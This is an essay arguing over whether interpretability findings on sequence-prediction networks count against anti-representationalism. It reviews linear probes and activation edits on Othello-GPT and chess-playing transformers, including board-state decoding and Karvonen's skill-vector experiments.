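# Emergent World Models in Sequence-Prediction Networks as Evidence Against Anti-Representationalism

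## What anti-representationalism denies and how trained networks are used against it

Anti-representationalism is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science that deny that inner representations explain all cognition, or even most of it. These views oppose the long-standing assumption that people and animals cope with the world by forming inner stand-ins for the things around them and computing over those stand-ins. Since the early 2020s, researchers have brought a new kind of evidence to the dispute. They have studied neural networks trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a move in a game or a fragment of a word, and found internal states from which they can read the position on a game board, the location of a city or the date of an event. Some philosophers and AI researchers infer that these networks represent a world. If they are right, training on prediction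 alone led the networks to rely on representations that nobody built in. Whether that is a problem for anti-representationalists depends on exactly what they deny.

### Representation, vehicle, content and covariation

A paper map of Toronto, the example that runs through Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025), is enough to fix the main terms. The map is a representation because it stands in for the city's streets, so that a driver who has never been there can steer by it. Its vehicle is the physical thing that does this work, a sheet of paper with ink on it. Its content is how it shows the city to be, for instance that one street crosses another. With content comes the possibility of error: if the two streets run parallel, the map is wrong, though there may be nothing the matter with the paper. Radical enactivists, the strictest critics of content, identify it with just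 such conditions of truth or accuracy, as Facchin explains in *Is radically enactive imagination really contentless?*

Covariation requires much less than representation does. A map's ink covaries with the ink the printer had in stock, and someone who knew the trade could infer one from the other. But the map does not represent the printer's stock and cannot be wrong about it. Such correlations are common throughout nature. Facchin's example is sea level, which covaries with the position of the moon.

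Yetman measures how much one thing reveals about another by their mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X), the entropy of X, is the average surprise in learning the value of X, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once the value of Y is known. Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, so its entropy is 1 bit. A road sign that is right nine times in ten, whichever state the bridge is in, leaves about 0.47 bits of surprise, so it carries about 0.53 bits of information about the bridge. The measure is symmetrical, so Toronto carries as much information about the map as the map does about Toronto. But Toronto does not represent the map, so representation requires more than information. Yetman adds that the system must be able to exploit the information, that exploiting it must enable robust behaviour towards the thing it is about, and that the state carrying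 it must play a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map does not meet these conditions if its owner cannot use the information in it.

### Three denials

Anti-representationalists deny, among other things, that explaining intelligent behaviour requires representations. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for this view by building robots, which he described in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991). They were composed of parallel "activity producers", each dealing with the world directly through perception and action, and they operated in ordinary offices without supervision. Brooks was objecting to something narrower than his title suggests. Jordanous, in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes his complaint that traditional AI demanded a one-to-one correspondence between the world and the agent's model of it, and his later remark that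 critics often accuse him of advocating no representation at all.

The philosopher Timothy van Gelder argued that James Watt's steam governor works without representations. The governor keeps an engine at constant speed using a spindle that turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms with metal balls at the ends. When the engine runs too fast, the arms swing up, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder reasoned that engineers explain the device without mentioning representations, and that the engine and arms influence each other continuously, in a way that the relation of "standing for" is too simple to capture. The philosopher William Bechtel disagreed in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. He argued that the angle of the arms carries information about the engine's speed, that the valve uses this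 angle, and that nobody understands why the governor works without seeing that the angle stands in for the speed. But if even a steam governor contains a representation, finding one in a neural network is not surprising.

Others applied the same dynamical approach, which describes a system by equations for its continuous change, to cases closer to cognition. Randall Beer evolved simulated agents that could perform simple discrimination and learning tasks, and analysed them with such equations. In *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance*, Chemero (2000) divided anti-representationalism into a thesis about what cognitive systems contain and a thesis about how to explain them. He gave reason to think the first was false, but thought the second might turn out to be true. In a 2009 book he called representational views of embodied cognition mistaken but chose not to argue the point.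 He preferred to present explanations that do without representations and leave the question to experiment, as Raleigh recounts in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*.

Anti-representationalists differ on how much cognition their denial covers. The robots, the governor and the simulated agents show at most that some sensible behaviour needs no representations. Raleigh defends a thesis of about that strength, that psychological explanation need not always ascribe representational content, and finding representations in a network could not refute it. Van Gelder made a broader claim. He offered the governor as a "landmark for models of cognition", and with Robert Port he presented dynamics as a rival paradigm to computation. A single good counterexample could refute a claim that general, provided the counterexample is a case of cognition.

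Enactivists understand cognition as an organism's active engagement with its surroundings, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several varieties of the view. Radical enactivism, developed by the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, makes a different denial from the one above, namely that basic minds have content. Basic minds are minds or mental activities that do not draw on language or other shared symbolic practices. On Hutto and Myin's account, Facchin explains, only people brought up in such practices have thoughts that can be true or false, and even then the content belongs to what they say and do, not to states of their brains. One of their examples is a person who pictures a big silver arch. The image is wrong as a judgement of how the Arc de Triomphe looks, but right as a judgement of how it would look if it were made of silver. Hutto and Myin conclude that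 the linguistic setting supplies the standard of correctness and that the image has none by itself.

Radical enactivists deny content to only part of cognition, though they think that part is nearly all of it, and they exempt what language users do with public symbols. They make no exception for mechanisms inside the head. Raleigh reads them as holding that the idea of content in a neural mechanism is a theoretical confusion. A counterexample would therefore have to be an inner state that is correct or incorrect in its own right, ideally in a system that has no part in language. Showing that a state covaries with something or guides behaviour would not be enough, because Hutto and Myin grant that neural states do both. Language models make awkward counterexamples because their training text is a product of the practices that radical enactivists consider the source of content. A network trained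 on game moves is a cleaner case, although people invented the game.

One can also accept representational explanations while denying that they pick out real representations. Raleigh illustrates the issue with the electronic calculator, a favourite example of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Even if the numerals on its display have meaning only because people use calculators to do sums, an engineer will still find it useful to say that this part of the circuit carries the one and that part stores an earlier result. At a small enough scale, such descriptions stop being useful and only physical description remains. A deflationist will say that they were only ever a convenience. Raleigh replies that this does not follow, because a description can be genuine at one scale and useless at another. Symons (2001), in *Explanation, Representation and the Dynamical Hypothesis*, makes the related argument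 that representational language is indispensable in psychology, but that systematic intelligent behaviour does not show that brains contain items that work like the symbols in a computer program.

Doubts about whether representations are real apply to all cognition, including human speech and reasoning, because they concern representational description wherever it is used. Deflationists expect such descriptions to be useful, so predictive success does not refute these doubts. Evidence that a description matches divisions in the system's internal machinery might count against them. Experiments on networks are interesting here because an experimenter can intervene in a network far more freely than in a brain.

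### How a transformer predicts, and how researchers look inside it

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error at some task. A sequence-prediction network's task is to assign a probability to every possible next item, given the items so far. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a trained model might rate "be" as the most likely continuation of "To be or not to". In a network trained on games, the items are moves.

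Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each item in its input into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention then updates each list with information from the lists for earlier items, weighting each by its relevance, and further units transform the result. After the last layer, the network converts the list for the last item into probabilities for the next item. The lists that the layers produce are the network's activations. The network's weights are fixed after training, but its activations change with every input, so anyone looking for the current position in a particular game would look in the activations.

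The goal a network was trained on does not fully describe what the network does. Millière and Buckner call the assumption that it does the redescription fallacy. An example is the argument that a network trained to predict can do nothing but predict, so there is nothing else to look for. Chatbots also go through later rounds of training with other goals. To find out what a network computes, researchers have to examine it, and they have two main tools for this.

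The first tool is the probe, a small separate model trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", for example, a network must track that the subject is plural, despite the singular noun just before the verb. A researcher feeds the network many sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to sort them. If the probe then succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about grammatical number. Yetman explains that probes are usually small and linear, computing little more than a weighted sum, because a powerful probe might work out the fact from information that the network never combines. But the failure of such a simple probe proves little, since the activations may contain the information in a form too complicated for it to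 extract.

A probe can also be accurate without detecting the property it was trained to detect. Yetman discusses an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA. Accuracy ranged from 72.2 to 97.3 per cent, but it fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones.

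An intervention tests whether the network uses the information, which no probe can settle. The researcher changes the activations while the network is running and watches the output. One method is to erase the information. Millière and Buckner report that when Lasri and colleagues removed information about grammatical number from a model's activations, the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects. Another method is to add a chosen vector to the activations, so that a state that carried "plural" now carries "singular". If the verb changes accordingly and other abilities stay the same, the state helped produce the verb. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because a second mechanism may have been doing the same job. An intervention may also alter two things at once, since one activation pattern can carry several kinds of information. Yetman recommends a check proposed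 by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, which is that probes for other properties should still give roughly the same answers after the intervention.

### The argument in five premises

With these tools the case against anti-representationalism takes the following form.

(1) Researchers can decode the state of a domain from the network.

(2) The network uses the decoded state.

(3) A state so used does the job of a representation.

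(4) A state that does this job has content.

(5) What holds of such networks counts against anti-representationalism about minds.

Yetman asserts (1) and (2) for at least one network, Othello-GPT, and so do Millière and Buckner. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes can decode the state of the board from its activations, and altering those activations changes the moves it predicts.

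Yetman then asserts (3) as a substantive claim. William Ramsey, a philosopher who has long criticised loose talk of representation, warned that the word explains nothing if every causal link between input and output qualifies, and Yetman's four conditions are meant to exclude that result. But Yetman is arguing against someone who thinks language models are giant look-up tables that retrieve memorised answers. Othello-GPT predicts legal moves in positions that its training games could not have contained, which a look-up table could not do, and Yetman sees no other serious rival to the representational account. Van Gelder would count a dynamical explanation, which is not a look-up table, as a serious rival, and Yetman allows that organisms sometimes manage by feedback loops without any inner proxies. Ruling out the look-up table therefore does not establish (3) against an anti-representationalist,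 and the case for it has to rest on the probes and interventions.

The two works differ on (4). Millière and Buckner hold that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong, and that probing and intervening do not by themselves show that a state meets this condition. They use the example of a frog whose neural state responds to flies and sometimes to bees. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. Counting the response to a bee as an error requires a theory of what the state is supposed to track, usually drawn from a history of selection or learning. They add that experiments can help again once there is such a theory. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether the probe reads "plural" at that moment, and whether correcting the activation corrects the verb.

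Yetman, by contrast, does not make the capacity for error a condition of representing. A driver who always misaligns the map with the compass will reliably get lost even if the map is accurate, so failure need not mean that a representation is false. Yetman also does not explain what fixes the content of a model's states, or say whether they are about text or the world beyond it. Yetman therefore gives no argument for (4), while Millière and Buckner give a conditional one. Radical enactivists attack this point with what Hutto and Myin call the hard problem of content, which is to explain in natural terms how states that merely covary with things could be true or false.

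Few authors seem to use the whole argument against enactivism, and neither of these works does. Millière and Buckner survey disputes about language models. Yetman assumes, as common ground for all sides, that representations are central to human language use and reasoning, so the paper is of little use against someone who rejects that assumption. Premise (5) therefore has much less published argument behind it than (1) or (2).

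Different premises threaten different denials. Someone who holds that no cognition requires representations has a problem if (1), (2), (3) and (5) are true, whether or not (4) is. Hutto and Myin can accept (1) to (3), and their view fails only if (4) also holds for a system outside language. A deflationist can accept (1) to (4) as a useful way of talking. Against all of these positions, (5) has to bridge the gap between systems that can sense their surroundings and systems that cannot. Brooks's robots could do without a model because they could always sense the office. A network that receives only a list of moves cannot see the board, so even a sceptic might expect it to form an internal substitute.

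## Othello-GPT: a board state decoded from a network and altered inside it

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, one playing black and the other white. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Black moves first, and a player who cannot trap anything passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

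Othello is a good test of premises (1) and (2), which concern decoding a state and the network's use of it. A transcript of a game lists the squares where the players placed discs, but not the discs' current colours. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, and a disc may change colour many times. Listing the legal next moves from a transcript therefore requires replaying the game or finding another way to the same answer.

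### A network trained on transcripts

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT from random weights to continue such transcripts. It has eight layers, each of which produces a list of 512 numbers for every move so far. Its vocabulary has 60 items, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (four discs fill the centre from the start). The input doesn't include the rules, the board or the disc colours, and doesn't mark squares such as B4 and C4 as neighbours.

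They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. Since the synthetic games involve no strategy, the main thing to learn from them is which moves are legal. Most later work uses the synthetic version, and "Othello-GPT" below means that one unless stated otherwise.

Li and colleagues tested the networks on games held back from training, checking whether the move each network rated most probable was legal. That move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases for the synthetic version and 5.17 per cent for the championship version. For an untrained network with random weights, the figure was 93.29 per cent.

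Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorise them all, but Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly. They chose one of the four possible first moves, removed every game that began with it (a quarter of all games), and trained a new network on 20 million of the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on sequences it had never received. They point out that some of the same positions may have come up in training through a different order of moves, but the network receives only moves, never positions.

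Looking only at the top-rated move is a lenient test. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. This total increased as games went on and reached 7.1 per cent at move 58. So the network follows the rules well, but less well towards the end of a game.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations at the latest move. Even at the best layer, their linear probe got 20.4 per cent of squares wrong, against 26.7 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network, so training the network seemed to have added little. A nonlinear probe, which passes the activations through a hidden layer of its own before classifying, got only 1.7 per cent wrong. They concluded that the network encodes the board,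 but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly at the best layer.

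A little algebra explains why the labels matter so much. Suppose the activations encode two facts about an occupied square. Let s be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when s and t have the same sign. A linear probe for colour has to find weights for which

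as + bt + c

is positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. A disc can be black in two ways, which give the sums a + b + c and −a − b + c. These add up to 2c, so c must be positive. A disc can be white in two ways, which give a − b + c and −a + b + c. These also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No weights can do both, however clearly the network encodes s and t. The linear probe still does better than guessing, partly because it can tell occupied squares from empty ones. A nonlinear probe can combine s with t, and the one that Li and colleagues used probably did just that, computing the colours from a code for "mine" and "yours".

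Independent evidence supports both ingredients. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own networks, used the same relabelling and got nearly the same accuracies. They and Nanda and colleagues also found attention operations that pick out every other move, with one collecting the moves of the player about to move and another the opponent's. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, retrained the network on 5 million games and decoded whose turn it was with more than 99 per cent accuracy. When Baldwin reversed this turn information in an early layer, the board that probes decoded from later layers changed to match the new turn order, with some mistakes.

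| Probe | Labels | Network | Squares wrong at the best layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess "empty") | – | – | 47% | Li and colleagues |
| Linear | black, white, empty | untrained | 26.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Linear | black, white, empty | trained | 20.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | untrained | 25.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | trained | 1.7% | Li and colleagues |
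| Linear | mine, yours, empty | trained | 0.4% | Nanda and colleagues |

The episode is a reason for caution about negative results. For a while, the best available evidence suggested that Othello-GPT had no linear code for the board, because researchers thought of the discs as black and white and probed for those categories.

### What an accurate probe leaves open

A successful probe can also mislead, because it may work out the answer itself. This risk is serious in Othello because the moves completely determine the position, so H(board|moves), the entropy introduced earlier, is zero. Any activations that preserve the list of moves therefore contain full information about the board, and a powerful enough probe could extract the moves and replay the game. Such a probe could succeed even if the network itself had never computed the position.

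Researchers check this by running the same probe on an untrained network. Random weights scramble the moves but keep some information about them, so a probe that could replay the game itself should do fairly well there. The nonlinear probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network and fewer than one in fifty on the trained one, so most of its success depends on something training produced. However, the published controls disagree. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on an untrained network gets only 34 to 37 per cent of squares right, while Li and colleagues' figures imply 71 to 73 per cent. The higher figures are the safer comparison, because a properly trained probe should at least match the 53 per cent that comes from always guessing "empty".

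An untrained network is also a weak opponent. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared probes with a method that uses no network at all. It predicts each square from simple facts about the transcript: whether anyone has played there, who did, and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would be if no disc ever flipped, and it gets about 80 per cent of squares right. The linear black/white probe, at 74 per cent in Garg's replication, does worse than that, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. For the "mine/yours" probe Garg calculates how much of the remaining gap it closes:

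U = (A − F) / (1 − F)

where A is the probe's accuracy and F is the accuracy of the simple method. With A at about 99 per cent and F at about 81, the probe recovers 92 per cent of what the simple method misses. A cleverer summary that roughly guessed at flips would raise F and lower U, as Garg acknowledges. But the summary would have to be very good to account for 99 per cent.

This is strong evidence for premise (1), but it does not settle premise (2). Hazineh and colleagues found a network that appears to encode the board without using it. They trained networks with one to eight layers, and even the one-layer network, which has a single attention operation, predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Linear probes decoded the board from a one-layer network with roughly 91 per cent accuracy, about the same as from the first layer of a deeper one. But when they altered the decoded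 board, the predictions of a four-layer network changed to match and those of a one-layer network did not. If this is right, premise (1) can be largely true of a network even when premise (2) is false of it.

### Changing the board inside the network

To see what an intervention should do, suppose White starts on D4 and E5, Black starts on D5 and E4, and Black opens at D3. This traps the white disc on D4 between two black ones, so it turns black and White has only E5 left. White can now play C3 (trapping D4), C5 (trapping D5) or E3 (trapping E4).

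Now an experimenter changes the network's activations so that the probe reads D4 as White's, and leaves the other squares alone. C3 is no longer legal, because the disc it would have trapped is White's own. C5 and E3 remain legal. And White can now trap discs against D4 as well as E5, which allows D2 (trapping D3), D6 (trapping D5) and F4 (trapping E4). If the network computes its predictions from the state that the probe reads, its top-rated moves should shift from C3, C5 and E3 to C5, D2, D6, E3 and F4. The transcript is still the single move D3, so the change can only come from the edit. (The opening moves that Li and colleagues list belong to the mirror image of this starting position, so on their network the squares would have different names.)

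No real game could produce the edited board. Black's first move always flips exactly one disc, which leaves four black discs and one white, but the edited board has three black and two white. This makes the example a harder test, because a network that had only stored which moves tend to follow which transcripts would have nothing stored for a position that no transcript leads to.

Li and colleagues made their edits with the nonlinear probe, by gradient descent, the same method that adjusts weights in training. Here the weights stay fixed and the activations change:

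x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

In this formula, x is the list of activations at the latest move, p(x) is the board that the probe decodes from it, and B′ is the board the experimenter wants. L measures how far p(x) is from B′. Its derivative gives the direction in which to change each activation, and α sets the size of the change. The experimenter repeats this step until p(x) matches B′, lets the network compute its next layer, and edits again, up to the last layer.

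The experimenters repeated the edits because a single one tended not to last. In one case they flipped the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and by the next layer the probe read its original colour again. Later layers draw on activations from earlier moves, which the experimenters had not edited. After further edits the new colour stayed.

For each test case they compared the network's N top-rated moves with the N moves that are legal on the edited board, and counted both wrong inclusions and omissions. In the D4 example N is five, and a network unaffected by the edit would still rank C3 near the top and make at least two errors. Over 1,000 cases with boards that legal play can reach, the average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 for predictions made without the edit. Over 1,000 cases with boards that legal play cannot reach, it was 0.06 against 2.59. Because the two lists have the same length,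 every wrong inclusion comes with an omission, so an average of 0.12 means that at least 94 per cent of the edits on reachable boards produced exactly the right set of moves.

One might suspect gradient descent of finding some strange pattern of activations that upsets the network in a convenient way. But the quantity it minimises refers only to the probe's reading of the board and never to the moves, so nothing in the procedure steers the network towards the right moves except by way of the board. Nanda and colleagues removed most of the remaining suspicion with a much simpler edit. A linear probe has a fixed direction for each state of each square, namely its list of weights for that state. They added this direction to the activations. In the notation of a later paper by Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*,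 the edit is

h′ = h + α · w / ‖w‖

where h is the list of activations, w is the probe's direction for the wanted state, ‖w‖ is its length and α is the strength of the edit. In the example White is about to move, so w would be the direction for "D4 is mine". Nanda and colleagues added it at every layer. They also tried erasing discs by adding the direction for "empty".

| Edit | Method | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it | Source |
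|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable boards | gradient descent | 2.68 | 0.12 | Li and colleagues |
| Flip a disc, unreachable boards | gradient descent | 2.59 | 0.06 | Li and colleagues |
| Flip a disc | vector addition | 2.72 | 0.10 | Nanda and colleagues |
| Erase a disc | vector addition | 2.73 | 0.02 | Nanda and colleagues |

With vector addition, the experimenter has little room to search for a convenient answer, because the probe fixes the direction in advance and only the strength needs tuning. It also confirms the "mine/yours" encoding in a way that probing could not, because pushing the activations along those directions has the effect expected from their labels.

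Nanda and colleagues then found a second way to produce the same kind of change. Their probes could also detect which discs the latest move had flipped (D4 in the example). When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for such a disc, instead of adding "mine" or "yours", the errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486. The improvement is smaller, but the "flipped" probe was never trained to detect colours. Its direction still moves the predictions towards the right board, which suggests that the network's handling of flips affects its choice of moves.

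### Where edits work and where they spill over

Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that edits worked best in the middle layers. Edits in the last two layers had no effect on the predicted moves, although probes are close to their most accurate there. The likely explanation is that the network has already used the board by then, and the later layers only retain some information about it. Li and colleagues similarly say that editing only the deepest layers leaves the network too little computation to work out moves for the new board. An accurate probe of a layer therefore doesn't show that the board state encoded there affects the predicted moves.

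It is less clear whether a single edit is enough. Nanda and colleagues had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed. Baldwin flipped two discs at once with one edit after the fourth layer and got nearly perfect results after some tuning of the edit's strength. Baldwin's results are individual examples rather than a benchmark average, so they show that editing one layer can be enough but don't establish that it usually is.

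Edits can also change squares they were not meant to change. In one of Baldwin's examples, flipping the disc on A1 should have made no difference to the legal moves, but the network wrongly gave B4 a low probability. The probe showed that the edit had also flipped the disc on B2, because the directions for the two squares overlap. The edit therefore fails Yetman's recommended check that other readings should stay the same. Yet the predictions were right for the board decoded after the edit, including the unintended flip, which is rather good evidence that they depend on the decoded state.

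Baldwin's most drastic experiment replaced the whole board in about 28,000 trials. Baldwin took a position from a different game, used the linear probe in reverse to calculate activations that would decode to it, and substituted these for the network's activations at the latest move. This destroys anything in those 512 numbers that the board probe does not capture. After edits in the fourth or fifth layer, the network still clearly separated legal from illegal moves for the substituted position, though its probabilities were not perfect. The network mostly undid edits in the first layers by restoring the original board, and late edits removed other information it needed to predict moves. If the network did not use the decoded board, replacing all the activations with ones calculated from that board should have ruined the predictions.

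### Replications and extensions in 2025 and 2026

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models with different designs, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the same data. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model chose illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rates rose to between about 3 and 6 per cent. Yuan and Søgaard avoided probes because of the weaknesses described above, and looked for a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's. The activations matched closely, which they consider stronger evidence for a board model than the earlier work. That seems too generous, because they compared the final hidden layers, from which the models compute their predictions. Models that predict the same moves might match there even if they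 did not use a board to predict them. The study does show that the ability to produce legal moves does not depend on the details of Li and colleagues' network.

Lee and colleagues repeated the vector edits on 1,000 new cases and got close to zero errors, even when they changed several squares at once. Their test was easier because they tried a range of strengths for each case and left out target boards on which some discs would be disconnected from the rest. Their result is best taken as evidence that edits combine, as one would expect of a linear code. It adds little to what Li and colleagues found about unreachable boards.

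The most informative extension is *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato 2026), which trained new networks on Othello and on variants with altered rules. In one variant, only the outermost two of the trapped discs flip. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a player may move next to any disc of their own colour. Linear "mine/yours" probes and edits by vector addition worked for all the games. In networks that had learned two games at once, directions found using ordinary Othello positions changed the predictions for the variant nearly as well as the variant's own directions did. Chawla and colleagues infer that these networks use one code for the board in both games.

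One of their results also suggests that probes read the board from the network rather than computing it themselves. Some transcripts are legal both in Othello and in the variant with disappearing discs, but lead to a different board in each. In a network trained on both games, the probe for Othello read about 99 per cent of squares correctly from such transcripts. The probe for the variant read only about 67 per cent, although it was accurate on ordinary games of the variant. After the first dozen moves, such transcripts are so rare among the variant's games that tracking its board for them would hardly have improved the network's predictions. A probe that replayed games from the list of moves should have managed these transcripts too, so the variant's probe probably failed because the network had not computed that board. This evidence is not decisive, because unusual inputs can also make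 a probe inaccurate for other reasons. But when Chawla and colleagues pushed the network's early layers towards the variant, the accuracy of the variant's probe rose from 67 to 77 per cent, which fits the same explanation.

### How far the predictions depend on the board

Othello-GPT does not always seem to complete the board before finding the legal moves, although *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes it as following roughly a two-step procedure, in which it first works out the board and then reads the legal moves from it. Nanda and colleagues tested the order of the steps by finding, for each position, the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest layer at which the legal moves ranked highest. From about move 30, the halfway point, the legal moves sometimes ranked highest at an earlier layer than the full board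 could be read, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained when they required only 90 per cent of the board, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

Late in a game, few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a network can do well with shortcuts that ignore most of the board. Probes also become less accurate, perhaps because an exact board is less useful by then or because the network fails to compute one and has to use something else. Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits had less effect in late positions. But when Nanda and colleagues edited every layer in positions after move 30, the average error fell from 1.988 to 0.112. The board representation therefore still affects late predictions, but something else contributes too. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several mechanisms for finding legal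 moves, and work reviewed by Cao and colleagues traces part of the computation to single units that apply local rules.

Premise (1) is true of Othello-GPT. A linear probe recovers nearly the whole board, simple facts about the transcript do not explain the probe's accuracy, and networks that other researchers trained from scratch give similar results. The premise is less true of the championship version, where even Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe got 9.4 per cent of squares wrong.

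Premise (2) is also true of Othello-GPT, if it means that the decoded board is one of the causes of the predicted moves. Changing the decoded board changes the predictions as the rules require, even for boards that cannot occur in play. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that the network finds legal moves only by using the decoded board, and the end-game results count against it. These experiments also do not settle whether the code is map-like, with relations among its parts that match relations among the squares. An edit to D4 could succeed just as well if the network stored the 64 squares as an unordered list.

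## Chess transformers: board state, player skill and adversarial games

The clearest results for Othello-GPT come from a network trained on random moves. The version trained on championship games encoded the board less accurately, so it was unclear whether networks learn an accurate board state only from huge sets of artificial games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship version had been trained on too few games. Chess was a good test because billions of real games are available online.

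### A network trained on real games

Karvonen trained two transformers on 16 million games that people played on the website Lichess. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million. The input is the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks predict it one character at a time. "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3 but doesn't specify the square it came from, and the record doesn't include the starting position.

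The smaller network made legal moves 99.6 per cent of the time and the larger one 99.8 per cent. Against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish 16, they scored 46 and 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. That setting plays at about 1300 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, while the average rating in the training games was 1690. Karvonen checked 100 of the networks' games and found that by the tenth turn none matched a game in the training data, so the networks weren't just replaying memorised games.

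Linear probes then classified each square as empty or as holding one of the six kinds of piece, labelled "mine" or "yours". They were correct for about 99.6 per cent of squares on the larger network and 99.1 per cent on the smaller one. Accuracy on untrained networks was about 75 per cent, probably because many squares are empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for most of a game. The gap is wider for individual pieces. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed pieces and false positives, the smaller network's probe scored 0.985 for the opponent's bishops, compared with 0.480 for the untrained network. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* has since proposed an algorithm by which a similar network computes the board state.

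### Deleting a piece

To test whether the networks use this board, Karvonen chose a piece the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2. He subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, without changing the text of the game, and drew five moves from the network's predictions. If the edit works, these moves should be legal on a board without the pawn. Over 5,000 positions, 92.0 per cent of the larger network's moves were legal on the edited board, compared with 40.5 per cent without the edit. The figures for the smaller network were 90.4 and 41.0 per cent.

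This is an easier test than the one for Othello-GPT, which compared the network's top moves with the full set of legal moves. Most moves by other pieces stay legal when one piece disappears, so a network could do well just by not moving that piece. The edit might suppress the piece's moves without removing it from any internal board. But Karvonen also checked the edited network's moves against the real board, where only 85.4 per cent were legal. At least 6.6 per cent of the moves were therefore legal only if the piece had gone, for example because another piece moved onto its square. Without the edit, about 0.1 per cent of the network's moves were illegal on the real board. The edit led the network to make new moves as well as to avoid old ones, as it should if the predictions depend on a board state.

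The edits had side effects, and in Karvonen's example the probe's readings of the other pawns became less distinct. Their success also depended heavily on the layer. Karvonen got the 90.4 per cent by editing several layers of the smaller network, but he also tried each layer alone:

| Layer edited | Moves legal on the edited board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
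| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Editing the fifth layer was nearly as good as editing several. Edits to the first two layers were worse than no edit, presumably because they disrupted all the later layers. Editing the last layer left the result close to the 41 per cent baseline.

### Skill, which the text never mentions

Strong and weak players choose different moves, so an estimate of the players' skill should help a network predict what comes next. Skill is harder to recover than the board state, because the moves determine the board completely but only give evidence about a player's rating, which is not in the text.

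Karvonen trained linear probes to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probes were right 90.5 per cent of the time for the larger network and 88.6 per cent for the smaller one, against about 70 per cent for untrained networks. Predicting the exact rating was less impressive, with an average error of 150 points compared with 215 for an untrained network. Most of the ratings fell in a narrow range, so even a poor method could get fairly close.

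He then made a "skill vector" by averaging the activations from 2,000 games between strong players and subtracting the average from 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding this vector should improve the network's play, and subtracting it should make it worse. The table gives scores over 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting. They differ slightly from the earlier scores because Karvonen limited Stockfish's search in another way.

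| Network | Start of game | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers | normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers | 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
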